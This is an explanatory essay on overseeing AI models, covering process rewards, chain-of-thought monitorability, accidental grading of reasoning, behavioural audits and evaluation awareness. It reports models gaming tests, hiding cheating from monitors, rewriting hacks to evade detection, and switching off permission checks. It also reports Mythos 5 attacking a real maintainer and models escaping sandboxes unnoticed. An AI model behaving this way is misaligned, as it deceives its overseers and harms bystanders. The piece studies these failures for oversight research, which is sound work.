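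The cheating also returned when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers scored each summary by how well a fixed copy of the model then made the decision. The trained model learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summary. Monte Carlo labels have the same weakness, because they score a step by what happens after it. They are the cheapest way to produce process rewards, but they lose much of the protection that Ought wanted from those rewards.

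MONA doesn't stop a model from gaming a single step. In the coding task, the agent could still write the expected test answers into its program. It could also learn to write steps that sound more useful than they are. Developers therefore have to make steps short enough for the overseer to judge, and the right length may be hard to find for a very capable model. MONA removes only the incentive that comes from training, so a model could still plan to cheat for other reasons.

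### Good methods that the overseer doesn't recognise

In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts at first, and they understood how good it was only after the game. An overseer who judged each move by foresight would probably have given it a low score, and Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. In Go, where the rules define winning exactly, failing to learn such moves would be a pure loss. When the outcome measure is flawed, a plan the overseer doesn't understand may be brilliant or a way of cheating, and the overseer can't tell which.

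Rewarding each step also has a large drawback when people can measure a good result but don't know how to produce one. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layouts. A program can score a layout by its power use and area, but judging each design step requires detailed expert knowledge. If the experts know only the standard approach, process rewards will train the model to follow it.

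In January 2025, before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Farquhar and colleagues considered AI systems too weak to need MONA and advised closer monitoring instead. They thought MONA might be worth its drawbacks sooner for developers who couldn't tolerate even rare hidden failures and didn't trust their monitors to catch them.

Competition could make developers reluctant to accept that disadvantage. Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledged that a developer can almost always improve a given measure by training the whole system on it, and that this approach had replaced systems built from understandable parts in image recognition and language processing. They hoped that people maintaining process-based systems could resist the pressure by rejecting changes that made the parts harder to understand. A commenter on Ought's post asked why they would keep such a rule when dropping it would improve their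 results. Another replied that they might keep it for their own benefit, since a system trained only on outcomes may fail when conditions change.

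## The practice of not grading a model's reasoning

A developer can learn a good deal about what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought. Process reward models usually score the steps of a visible solution, but a developer could also reward or penalise the chain of thought itself. This can make the chain of thought less useful as evidence of what the model is doing.

Return to the example in which an agent's honest attempts pass the tests 30% of the time and an exploit always passes. A monitor, which is a second model that reads the agent's reasoning, raises an alarm if the reasoning mentions cheating. The table shows the average reward for three kinds of attempt:

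| Attempt | If only the tests count | If an alarm cancels the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheating, with the plan in the reasoning | 1 | 0 |
| Cheating, without the plan in the reasoning | 1 | 1 |

If the reward depends only on the tests, the agent gains nothing by leaving its plan to cheat out of its reasoning. If the developer tries to penalise cheating by cancelling the reward when the reasoning sets off an alarm, the agent is penalised only for writing about cheating, and cheating without mentioning it earns over three times as much as honest work.

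### OpenAI's experiment

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) first measured how much reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor. While OpenAI was training a frontier model on programming tasks, the model discovered two ways to avoid the tests, both of which worked in nearly every task. An older model, GPT-4o, acted as the monitor.

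| What the monitor read | Share of this cheating it caught | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 60% | 81% |
| Actions and reasoning | 95% | 77% |

The last column is approximate because it counts alarms about other kinds of cheating as mistakes. The monitor worked during training, so the team could fix faulty tests as the model found them.

The researchers then made a monitor part of the reward, this time training less advanced agents. The agents had to repair small programs until the programs passed their tests. They could edit the tests, although their instructions forbade this. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after the researchers restored the original tests. The researchers trained one agent only to pass the tests and another to pass them without setting off a monitor that read its reasoning.

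Both agents learned to cheat. The ordinary agent cheated more and more, but it wrote about its plans so openly that, from halfway through training, the monitor caught almost all of its cheating. The penalised agent produced more honest solutions and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of that cheating.

Early in training, the agent trained with the penalty solved more tasks honestly than the ordinary agent and cheated no more. This benefit didn't last, perhaps because hidden cheating, like other exploits, spread slowly at first and then quickly. A developer could stop training in time if it had an independent measure of cheating, as the researchers did for these simple tasks, but developers usually don't have one.

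The monitor can also filter solutions after training, without affecting the reward. Baker and colleagues had each agent try up to 32 times until the monitor accepted a solution. From about a quarter of the way through training, cheating rose quickly among the penalised agent's accepted solutions but stayed rare among the ordinary agent's. By the middle of training, however, the ordinary agent often produced nothing the monitor would accept.

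These cheats were simple enough to need little reasoning, and the monitor used in the reward couldn't see the agent's actions. More complicated cheating may be harder to do without writing about it, although Baker and colleagues expected this to become less of an obstacle as models improved. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) advised developers not to put strong pressure on reasoning and to be extremely cautious even with light pressure.

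### A rule on the developer

A promise not to grade reasoning is a process rule on the developer that forbids a process reward on the model. According to Baker and colleagues, the experiment complicates Ought's case for process rewards, since grading a model's reasoning can make that reasoning harder to interpret. They want developers to keep some outcome rewards so that models can reason freely, and suggest that process rewards might apply to only part of the reasoning.

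Keeping the promise not to grade a model's reasoning can leave a company with reasoning that is longer or less polite than it wants. Shorter reasoning would save money, because the company pays for every token, and more polite reasoning would be easier to show to customers. A separate model can write a summary for customers, but the savings are harder to replace. Baker and colleagues call the lost performance or extra expense a "monitorability tax".

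Good behaviour in tests can't show that a developer kept its promise not to grade a model's reasoning. If a monitor raises no alarms, the model may be behaving well or may have learned to leave out whatever sets the monitor off, a point that *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) makes in its title. Frank reasoning is also weak evidence. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026; CoT means chain of thought) praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding Anthropic's mistake and noted how openly OpenAI's models described their misbehaviour. OpenAI later found that it had made the same mistake. Only the training code and records could show whether a developer graded the reasoning, and outsiders seldom see them.

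### Measuring monitorability

Developers can at least measure whether reasoning remains informative. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper that OpenAI published in December 2025, used 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- **Intervention:** researchers change the prompt, such as by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- **Process:** a mathematics or physics problem has only a few known routes to the right answer, and the monitor looks for one of them in the reasoning.
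- **Outcome-property:** researchers already know something about what the model did, and the monitor has to detect it. For example, if a programming task is impossible, a model that passes the tests must have cheated.

The basic score is

share of real cases the monitor flags × share of other cases it correctly leaves alone

Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 attempts. A monitor that never raises an alarm is right 80% of the time, but it catches none of the cheats and correctly passes all the honest attempts, so its score is 0 × 1 = 0. A monitor that flags attempts by tossing a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that catches 18 of the 20 cheats and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 honest attempts scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The score doesn't depend on how common cheating is, so researchers can use it to compare models that cheat at different rates.

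Hints require an adjustment, because a model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it picks that answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. The hint must then be responsible for at least

(85% − 25%) / 85% = 71%

of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 71% of them gets full marks for catching real cases. This is generous. If the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four answers, the hint causes 94% of the hinted answers, so the monitor could miss a quarter of these and still get full marks.

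Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs didn't reduce monitorability much. They also trained models to be hard to monitor, to test whether the evaluations would detect this. Rewarding generally uninformative reasoning lowered the overall score sharply. Penalising mentions of three topics, including reward hacking, lowered the score on only one of the 13 evaluations. The researchers suspect that these topics seldom came up in training. A loss of monitorability on a few topics could therefore go unnoticed unless an evaluation covers them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that the evaluations may be unrealistic and that models may recognise them as tests.

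### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had let the reward code read chains of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic didn't know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it might have made the model somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning out of sight.

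Redwood Research lists two earlier incidents. In one, another error exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. In the other, which involved Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have decided clearly whether it wanted to avoid grading reasoning.

The larger error would have been easy to find. If someone had looked at what the reward code received in 100 random episodes, the chance of seeing at least one exposed chain of thought would have been

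1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ = 99.98%

The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. For such cases, Redwood Research suggests an automated check that changes the reasoning in a recorded attempt, leaves everything else the same, and tests whether the reward changes. It estimated that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty tasks would have taken one person a couple of weeks. Redwood Research finds the incidents worrying mainly as a sign of how a company might handle more dangerous models. It also notes that Anthropic's safety case didn't rely much on readable reasoning, so keeping the reasoning readable was not a top priority.

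OpenAI found its own errors when it built an automated system to detect graded reasoning and ran it on past training. For several released models, the graders had been able to read the reasoning in part of the training. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI gave two reasons to think that little harm had resulted:

1. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores.
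2. The models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to outside researchers, and Redwood Research responded with *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about releasing the models that news of the accidental grading would otherwise have caused.

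The rest of the concern is about effects too small for OpenAI to measure. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree on 3% of attempts, so OpenAI's comparison couldn't rule out that reading the reasoning had changed 1% of scores. One percent of 1.5% would be only 0.015% of all attempts. But if the training run covered ten trillion tokens, which is the reviewer's guess, 0.015% is 1.5 billion tokens. That may be more than almost any published experiment has used to study how quickly grading damages reasoning.

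The monitorability score could also miss a serious change. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered its score only in those attempts. Training would teach the model not to mention the wish, while its reasoning on the 13 evaluations stayed the same. The reviewer estimated around a 3% chance that something like this had happened. A monitor would probably still notice if the model tried to do something harmful, but the developer would have lost an early warning.

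These judgements depend partly on trusting OpenAI, which stated some conclusions without publishing the evidence for them. The reviewer wrote that the case would not persuade a reader who suspected the company of selective reporting.

### When only the answers are graded

Even if a developer never grades a model's reasoning, grading its answers can change how it reasons. The same weights produce both, so a model that learns to keep certain things out of its answers may also keep them out of its reasoning. Researchers call this spillover. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. He also guesses that spillover is a bigger cause of this than Anthropic's accidents, because Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between reasoning and answering.

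A faulty outcome reward can also leave reasoning uninformative. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on three tasks with rewards that contradicted the instructions. They never graded the reasoning. For comparison, they trained the same models with correct rewards. The table gives averages across the models:

| Task | What the faulty reward favoured | Cheating, correct reward | Cheating, faulty reward | Monitorability score |
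|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% | 0.21 |
| Compare two equally good answers | Preferring the one from Gemini | 0% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Write a program | Passing some tests but not all | 14% | 62% | 0.16 |

The monitor flagged only 18% of the cheating. The models mostly reasoned about the prompt's instructions, while their answers followed the reward. Yan and Hewitt partly corrected this without knowing in advance what was wrong with the reward. They used another model to infer from examples what the reward favoured, then added its description to the prompts during training. This raised the monitorability score by 0.24 or 0.42 on average, depending on the version of the score.

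A reward that contradicts the instructions every time is extreme, since most real rewards are wrong only occasionally. Still, the experiment suggests that if a developer's tests are bad enough, its model could produce reasoning that hides cheating even when the developer keeps its promise not to grade reasoning.

### How much grading does harm

Nobody can yet calculate how much grading of a model's reasoning is safe. OpenAI investigated this with experiments that graded reasoning in various ways. All but one involved more graded attempts than the training of any released model whose reasoning had been graded, and the reasoning didn't change substantially in the respects that OpenAI examined. Redwood Research found this persuasive for those respects, but pointed out that others, such as whether a model occasionally mentions a harmful aim, might change after much less grading.

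A test by Anthropic gives some idea of how much repetition matters. Anthropic took records of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably detected and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to be less noticeable. After one rewrite, the monitor still detected every hack often enough to rate it as a severe problem. When the model had up to 50 tries and could read the monitor's explanations, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level. Anthropic considers this setup unrealistically harsh, since it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

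The direction of the pressure matters as well as the amount. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, the tests rewarded cheating while the monitor penalised writing about it, so the two parts of the reward conflicted. A developer could instead reward a model for being open. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) started with a customer-support model that had learned from invented documents to deny product defects. The documents also described a monitor and a threat of shutdown, and this alone made the model's reasoning less revealing, although nobody had graded it. Further training for informative reasoning had a large effect:

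| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Denied a real defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

This is strong evidence against treating all grading of reasoning as harmful, though it comes from one artificial setting.

Such a reward needs careful design. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) adds something to a prompt that could influence the answer, such as a hint. The model earns 4 points if it follows the influence and admits this in its reasoning, loses 2 if it does only one of these, and gets 0 if it does neither. A model that ignores a bad hint therefore earns less than one that follows the hint and admits it, so training could make models easier to influence as well as more open about it.

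### Whether readable reasoning will last

Other changes may make reasoning less readable even if developers never grade it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports tests of frontier models which found that several properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, mathematics problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes.

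Better pre-training seems to be one cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text more accurately after pre-training can do more without written reasoning, as can models with certain architectural changes. It predicts that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond monitoring chains of thought.

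Models may also be gaining control over what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that 13 models obeyed instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding a keyword, at most 15.4% of the time. Reinforcement learning reduced this ability more than tenfold in one small open model. By November, OpenAI had reported that reinforcement learning and training on other models' outputs could increase this ability. The UK tests found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

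Redwood Research therefore thinks campaigners and company staff would be mistaken to focus too much on preventing the grading of reasoning. Spillover, and training on the outputs of earlier models whose reasoning was already less open, may do more damage than a small amount of accidental grading. But a ban on grading is easy to check compared with giving up better pre-training, so it can be worth keeping even if it removes only a minor cause of less open reasoning.

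*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had recommended that frontier developers consider the effect on monitorability of all their development decisions. This was broader than a ban and would include the choice of architecture and training data. OpenAI's chief scientist was a co-author. In September 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported safety researchers' concerns that OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text.

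## Audits that test a model's behaviour

If a model's reasoning becomes harder to read, an auditor can still watch what the model does. A behavioural audit needs only black-box access, so an outsider can run one without knowing how the developer trained the model. For a coding agent, it might go like this:

1. Choose a property, such as "never deletes customer data without permission". The auditor has to settle unclear cases, such as whether moving records to an archive counts.
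2. Build test cases that might lead the agent to delete something, such as a full disk or a vague request to tidy up a practice database.
3. Run the agent with the tools and settings that customers use. Each case needs several runs, because the same prompt can lead to different actions.
4. Score the runs. A program can check whether the records still exist, but a person or a second model has to judge whether an ambiguous message gave permission.
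5. Use the scores to estimate how often the agent would delete data in real use.

Developers now automate much of this testing. One model, the investigator, plays the user and often invents the results of the tested model's actions, and another judges how the tested model behaved. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic used both Mythos Preview and the older Opus 4.6 in these roles and found no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself.

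### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the agent deletes nothing in 3,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

*p* ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

If an agent passes all 3,000 tests in an audit, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%, because an agent with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such audits. If customers use the agent ten million times a day, a 0.1% rate means 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, but 3,000 clean tests can't establish that.

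An auditor needs about three million tests without a failure to support an upper bound of one in a million on a model's failure rate. The aviation standard of one in a billion would take three billion such tests, or 95 years at one test a second.

The tests must also be independent. If the auditor runs 100 situations 30 times each, and the situation alone determines whether the agent fails, the 3,000 runs contain no more information than 100 would, and the bound is 3%. If the judge scoring the runs misses one failure in five, the original bound also rises, from 0.1% to 0.125%.

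A much bigger problem arises if real use differs from the tests. Say 1% of real use involves situations that the auditor left out, such as live records with no backup. The tests reveal nothing about these, so in the worst case the agent fails every time. The bound on its overall failure rate becomes

99% × 0.1% + 1% × 100% ≈ 1.1%

or 110,000 failures a day. More tests of the old kind could never bring it below 1%.

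### New York City's hiring law

New York City has required one kind of behavioural audit since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that relies heavily on software to score or rank job applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the software. The auditor compares how the software treats people of different sexes and races, using the impact ratio:

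impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate

If a tool recommends 100 of 200 men and 72 of 200 women for interview, the rates are 50% and 36%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.72. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law. Small groups make the ratio unreliable. With only 20 women, one more recommendation would raise it from 0.70 to 0.80.

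The law doesn't require a ratio of 0.8, or any other result, so it is a process rule even though the audit measures outcomes.

*Null Compliance* (2024) examined the law five months after it took effect. A team of 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The study could not establish how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer largely decides for itself whether the law covers its software. If two employers used the same tool, only the one that gave the tool's score more weight than any other factor would need an audit.

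Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with poor results also had good reason to keep them private. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost much more. If 60 of 100 audited employers had ratios above 0.8 and only those 60 published, the public would see only ratios above 0.8.

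Enforcement did little to correct this. The law relied on complaints, but applicants seldom know what software an employer uses. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), which cites poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. The city had found one problem among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to aiauditsusa.pages.dev's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The city has since promised to enforce the law more actively. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the responsible department to be more aggressive in general, with more money and staff.

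### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Employers in New York could avoid an audit or hide its results. Volkswagen went further and made its diesel cars behave differently during emissions tests.

Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed pattern of speeds. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars, two Volkswagens and a BMW, in a laboratory and on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. In the laboratory, both Volkswagens met the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

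The International Council on Clean Transportation, which commissioned the study, hoped to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones and wasn't looking for fraud.

Hills, cold weather and hard acceleration can all raise a car's emissions, so higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory don't by themselves prove cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014. When California's regulator tested repaired cars, their emissions on the road were still too high. Regulators then threatened to withhold approval for the 2016 models, and in September 2015 the company admitted that its software detected the official test and turned up the emissions controls. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

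The road test worked because it measured the same property of the same cars under conditions the manufacturer hadn't prepared for. But it couldn't distinguish gaming from an honest distribution shift. Establishing which it was took further tests, pressure from regulators and an admission about the software.

### Tuning to public rankings

AI developers can also enter a special version of their product in a test. On LMArena, a public ranking, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, and it came second. The publicly released version later ranked 32nd. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had fudged the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks (standard sets of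 test tasks).

A developer can gain from private trials even without tuning anything. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. This is Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional failure, because picking the highest score also picks the largest upward error.

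Benchmarks can also leak into training data, which researchers call contamination. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) tested for this on a well-known benchmark of real software bugs. It gave models a bug's description, but not the project, and asked which file contained the bug. Models named the correct file up to 76% of the time, compared with at most 53% for projects outside the benchmark. The difference suggests that they partly remembered the projects or the bugs. This can happen without cheating, because benchmark tasks spread across the internet and developers collect training text from there.

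New or secret questions reduce contamination, but an auditor who runs secret questions on the developer's computers has sent them to the developer.

### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected tests, but an AI model can work out for itself that it may be in one. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered this problem while investigating an accident in its own laboratory.

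In July 2026 AISI was measuring how well several models could hack. Each model had open internet access and some safety filters off, and had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI found no resulting harm.

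Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, first recreated this run with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Once the summary included about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm and was out of scope. It still attacked in every run, even with all 16. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An auditor who only questioned the model would have thought it much safer than it was.

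They then built 100 simulated hacking exercises and tested eight models on them. The second column of the table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Attempted attacks | Main reason given for not attacking | Runs in which it stated that its tool results were fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
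| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

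GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it predicted that an attack would fail. It might attack if attacking were easier or it were more capable.

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment (whether they act as intended and respect limits). Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, though it identified the test's purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the newer models were better aligned or just better at recognising the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

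In an AISI test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技) reported in December. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

### Why awareness doesn't prove different behaviour

A model may know that it is being tested and still behave as usual. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes this awareness from "evaluation sensitivity", which is how much a model's behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is in a test. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude allow the model to point out that it may be in a test but ask it to behave the same whether or not it is being tested.

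A model might recognise 900 out of 1,000 tests as tests. If it misbehaves in none of those and in 5 of the other 100, its overall misbehaviour rate is 0.5%. But if real use resembles the tests it didn't recognise, the expected rate in real use is 5%. If it instead misbehaves in 5% of each group, recognising the tests has made no difference.

Even the first result wouldn't prove that awareness of being tested improved the model's behaviour. The tests that look most artificial may also give the model the least reason to misbehave. A better experiment would run each test twice, changing only the clues that reveal it is a test, and compare the results.

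Awareness can also make behaviour worse. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it believes nobody will get hurt, so the test overstates the danger. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks this way, but on poor grounds. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take misbehaviour seriously even if the model states that it is in a simulation, because some models also state this in real use.

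Anthropic goes somewhat beyond measuring awareness by looking inside the model for signs that treating the situation as a test influenced a concrete choice. It found such signs in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. As cheema points out, these figures don't measure whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. They also aren't comparable with AISI's 96%, which counts any run in which the model considered that it might be in a test.

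Models may also be more likely to recognise a test in the scenarios where testing matters most. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The figure rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with great autonomy.

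### Making tests more like real use

One response is to build more realistic tests. Inconsistent results often reveal that a tool is fake, and AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) tells software companies to avoid this problem. Tests also have to become more realistic as models get better at detecting them. AISI found that every model it tested, including Mythos Preview, could reliably distinguish AISI's test scenarios from records of real use when asked to.

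Realism also conflicts with safety. AISI's July exercise was realistic partly because it used the real internet, which also let Mythos 5 target a real person. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests. The later simulations put nobody at risk, but GPT-6 Astra usually concluded that they were fake.

Auditors can instead start from records of real use. Anthropic has given models copies of its own internal code and had them continue sessions that users had begun, including some that had led to worrying behaviour. This removes many of the clues that a scenario is invented. But once the model does something the original model didn't, the record no longer shows what would happen next, and the auditor has to simulate the rest. The sessions also go out of date when the developer adds a new tool or starts selling to hospitals, and customers may not want auditors to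 read their work.

Unannounced tests are a better way to stop developers from gaming an audit. An auditor who buys access through an ordinary account gets the same model as everyone else, so the developer can't substitute a special version as Meta did on LMArena. This works only after release, and a model can detect that a task is artificial even if its developer doesn't know about the audit.

### Monitoring after release

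Monitoring real use avoids the need to imitate it and can find failures too rare for a test to catch. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and caught the model getting around faulty permission checks and, very rarely, starting other agents with those checks switched off. Anthropic says these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. At a rate of 0.01%, 3,000 tests would have only a 26% chance of finding at least one case.

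Anthropic set aside 24 hours for about a dozen kinds of alignment test before employees could use Mythos Preview in agent tools. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use within the company. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that oversight should therefore rely less on tests before release and more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them live and renewing permission regularly.

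Monitoring can also miss incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests in which Claude had internet access, and these contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four cases and no others as serious.

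A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged one of Mythos 5's break-ins, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A monitor that reads only actions avoids this problem but has less information. In December AISI reported on tests of such a monitor in which models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to confine them. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of escape attempts by a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

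Monitoring real use can limit harm, but it may detect a failure only after it has harmed someone. It works much better for frequent, reversible mistakes than for a catastrophe that happens once.

### Failures nobody predicted

An auditor can discover that a system fails without a theory of how it works. AISI set out to measure hacking skill, not whether models would attack bystanders, and the researchers in West Virginia didn't know about Volkswagen's software. A checklist of approved methods would have missed both problems unless its author had already thought of them.

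Scoring only whether Mythos 5 retrieved the protected data would have missed the attack on the maintainer. AISI discovered the attack because its security team saw unusual data leaving the research systems and then read the records. Auditors therefore need to keep full logs and examine them for more than the property they set out to test.

A failure is also much stronger evidence than a pass. One attack was enough to prove that Mythos 5 could attack a real person. It attacked in nine of 43 runs, so its rate in that exercise was probably between about 11% and 35%. That estimate is precise enough to justify restricting the model even before anyone understands why it attacked.

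## Audits that inspect a developer's methods and a model's internals

Testing can reveal that a model attacks bystanders, but not what in its training led to the attacks or whether its developer would have noticed them. To find out, an auditor has to see things that customers can't:

| What the auditor inspects | Examples | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| The company's procedures | Risk assessments, monitoring systems, interviews with staff | Does anyone follow up the monitor's alarms? |
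| The records of training | Training data, reward code, logs | Did the reward depend on the model's chain of thought? |
| The model's internals | Its weights, and the numbers it computes as it reads and writes | Are there signs of lying when the reply looks honest? |

Procedures and training records concern how the developer made the model. A model's internals, like its behaviour, are part of the finished product, but inspecting them takes the same privileged access as inspecting procedures and records, because anyone who obtains the weights can copy the model. Auditors can also use records to answer questions that tests of a finished model can't. OpenAI learned only by scanning past training runs that its graders had read some models' reasoning.

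### Four levels of assurance

A reader of an audit report needs to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the audit can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best existing practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
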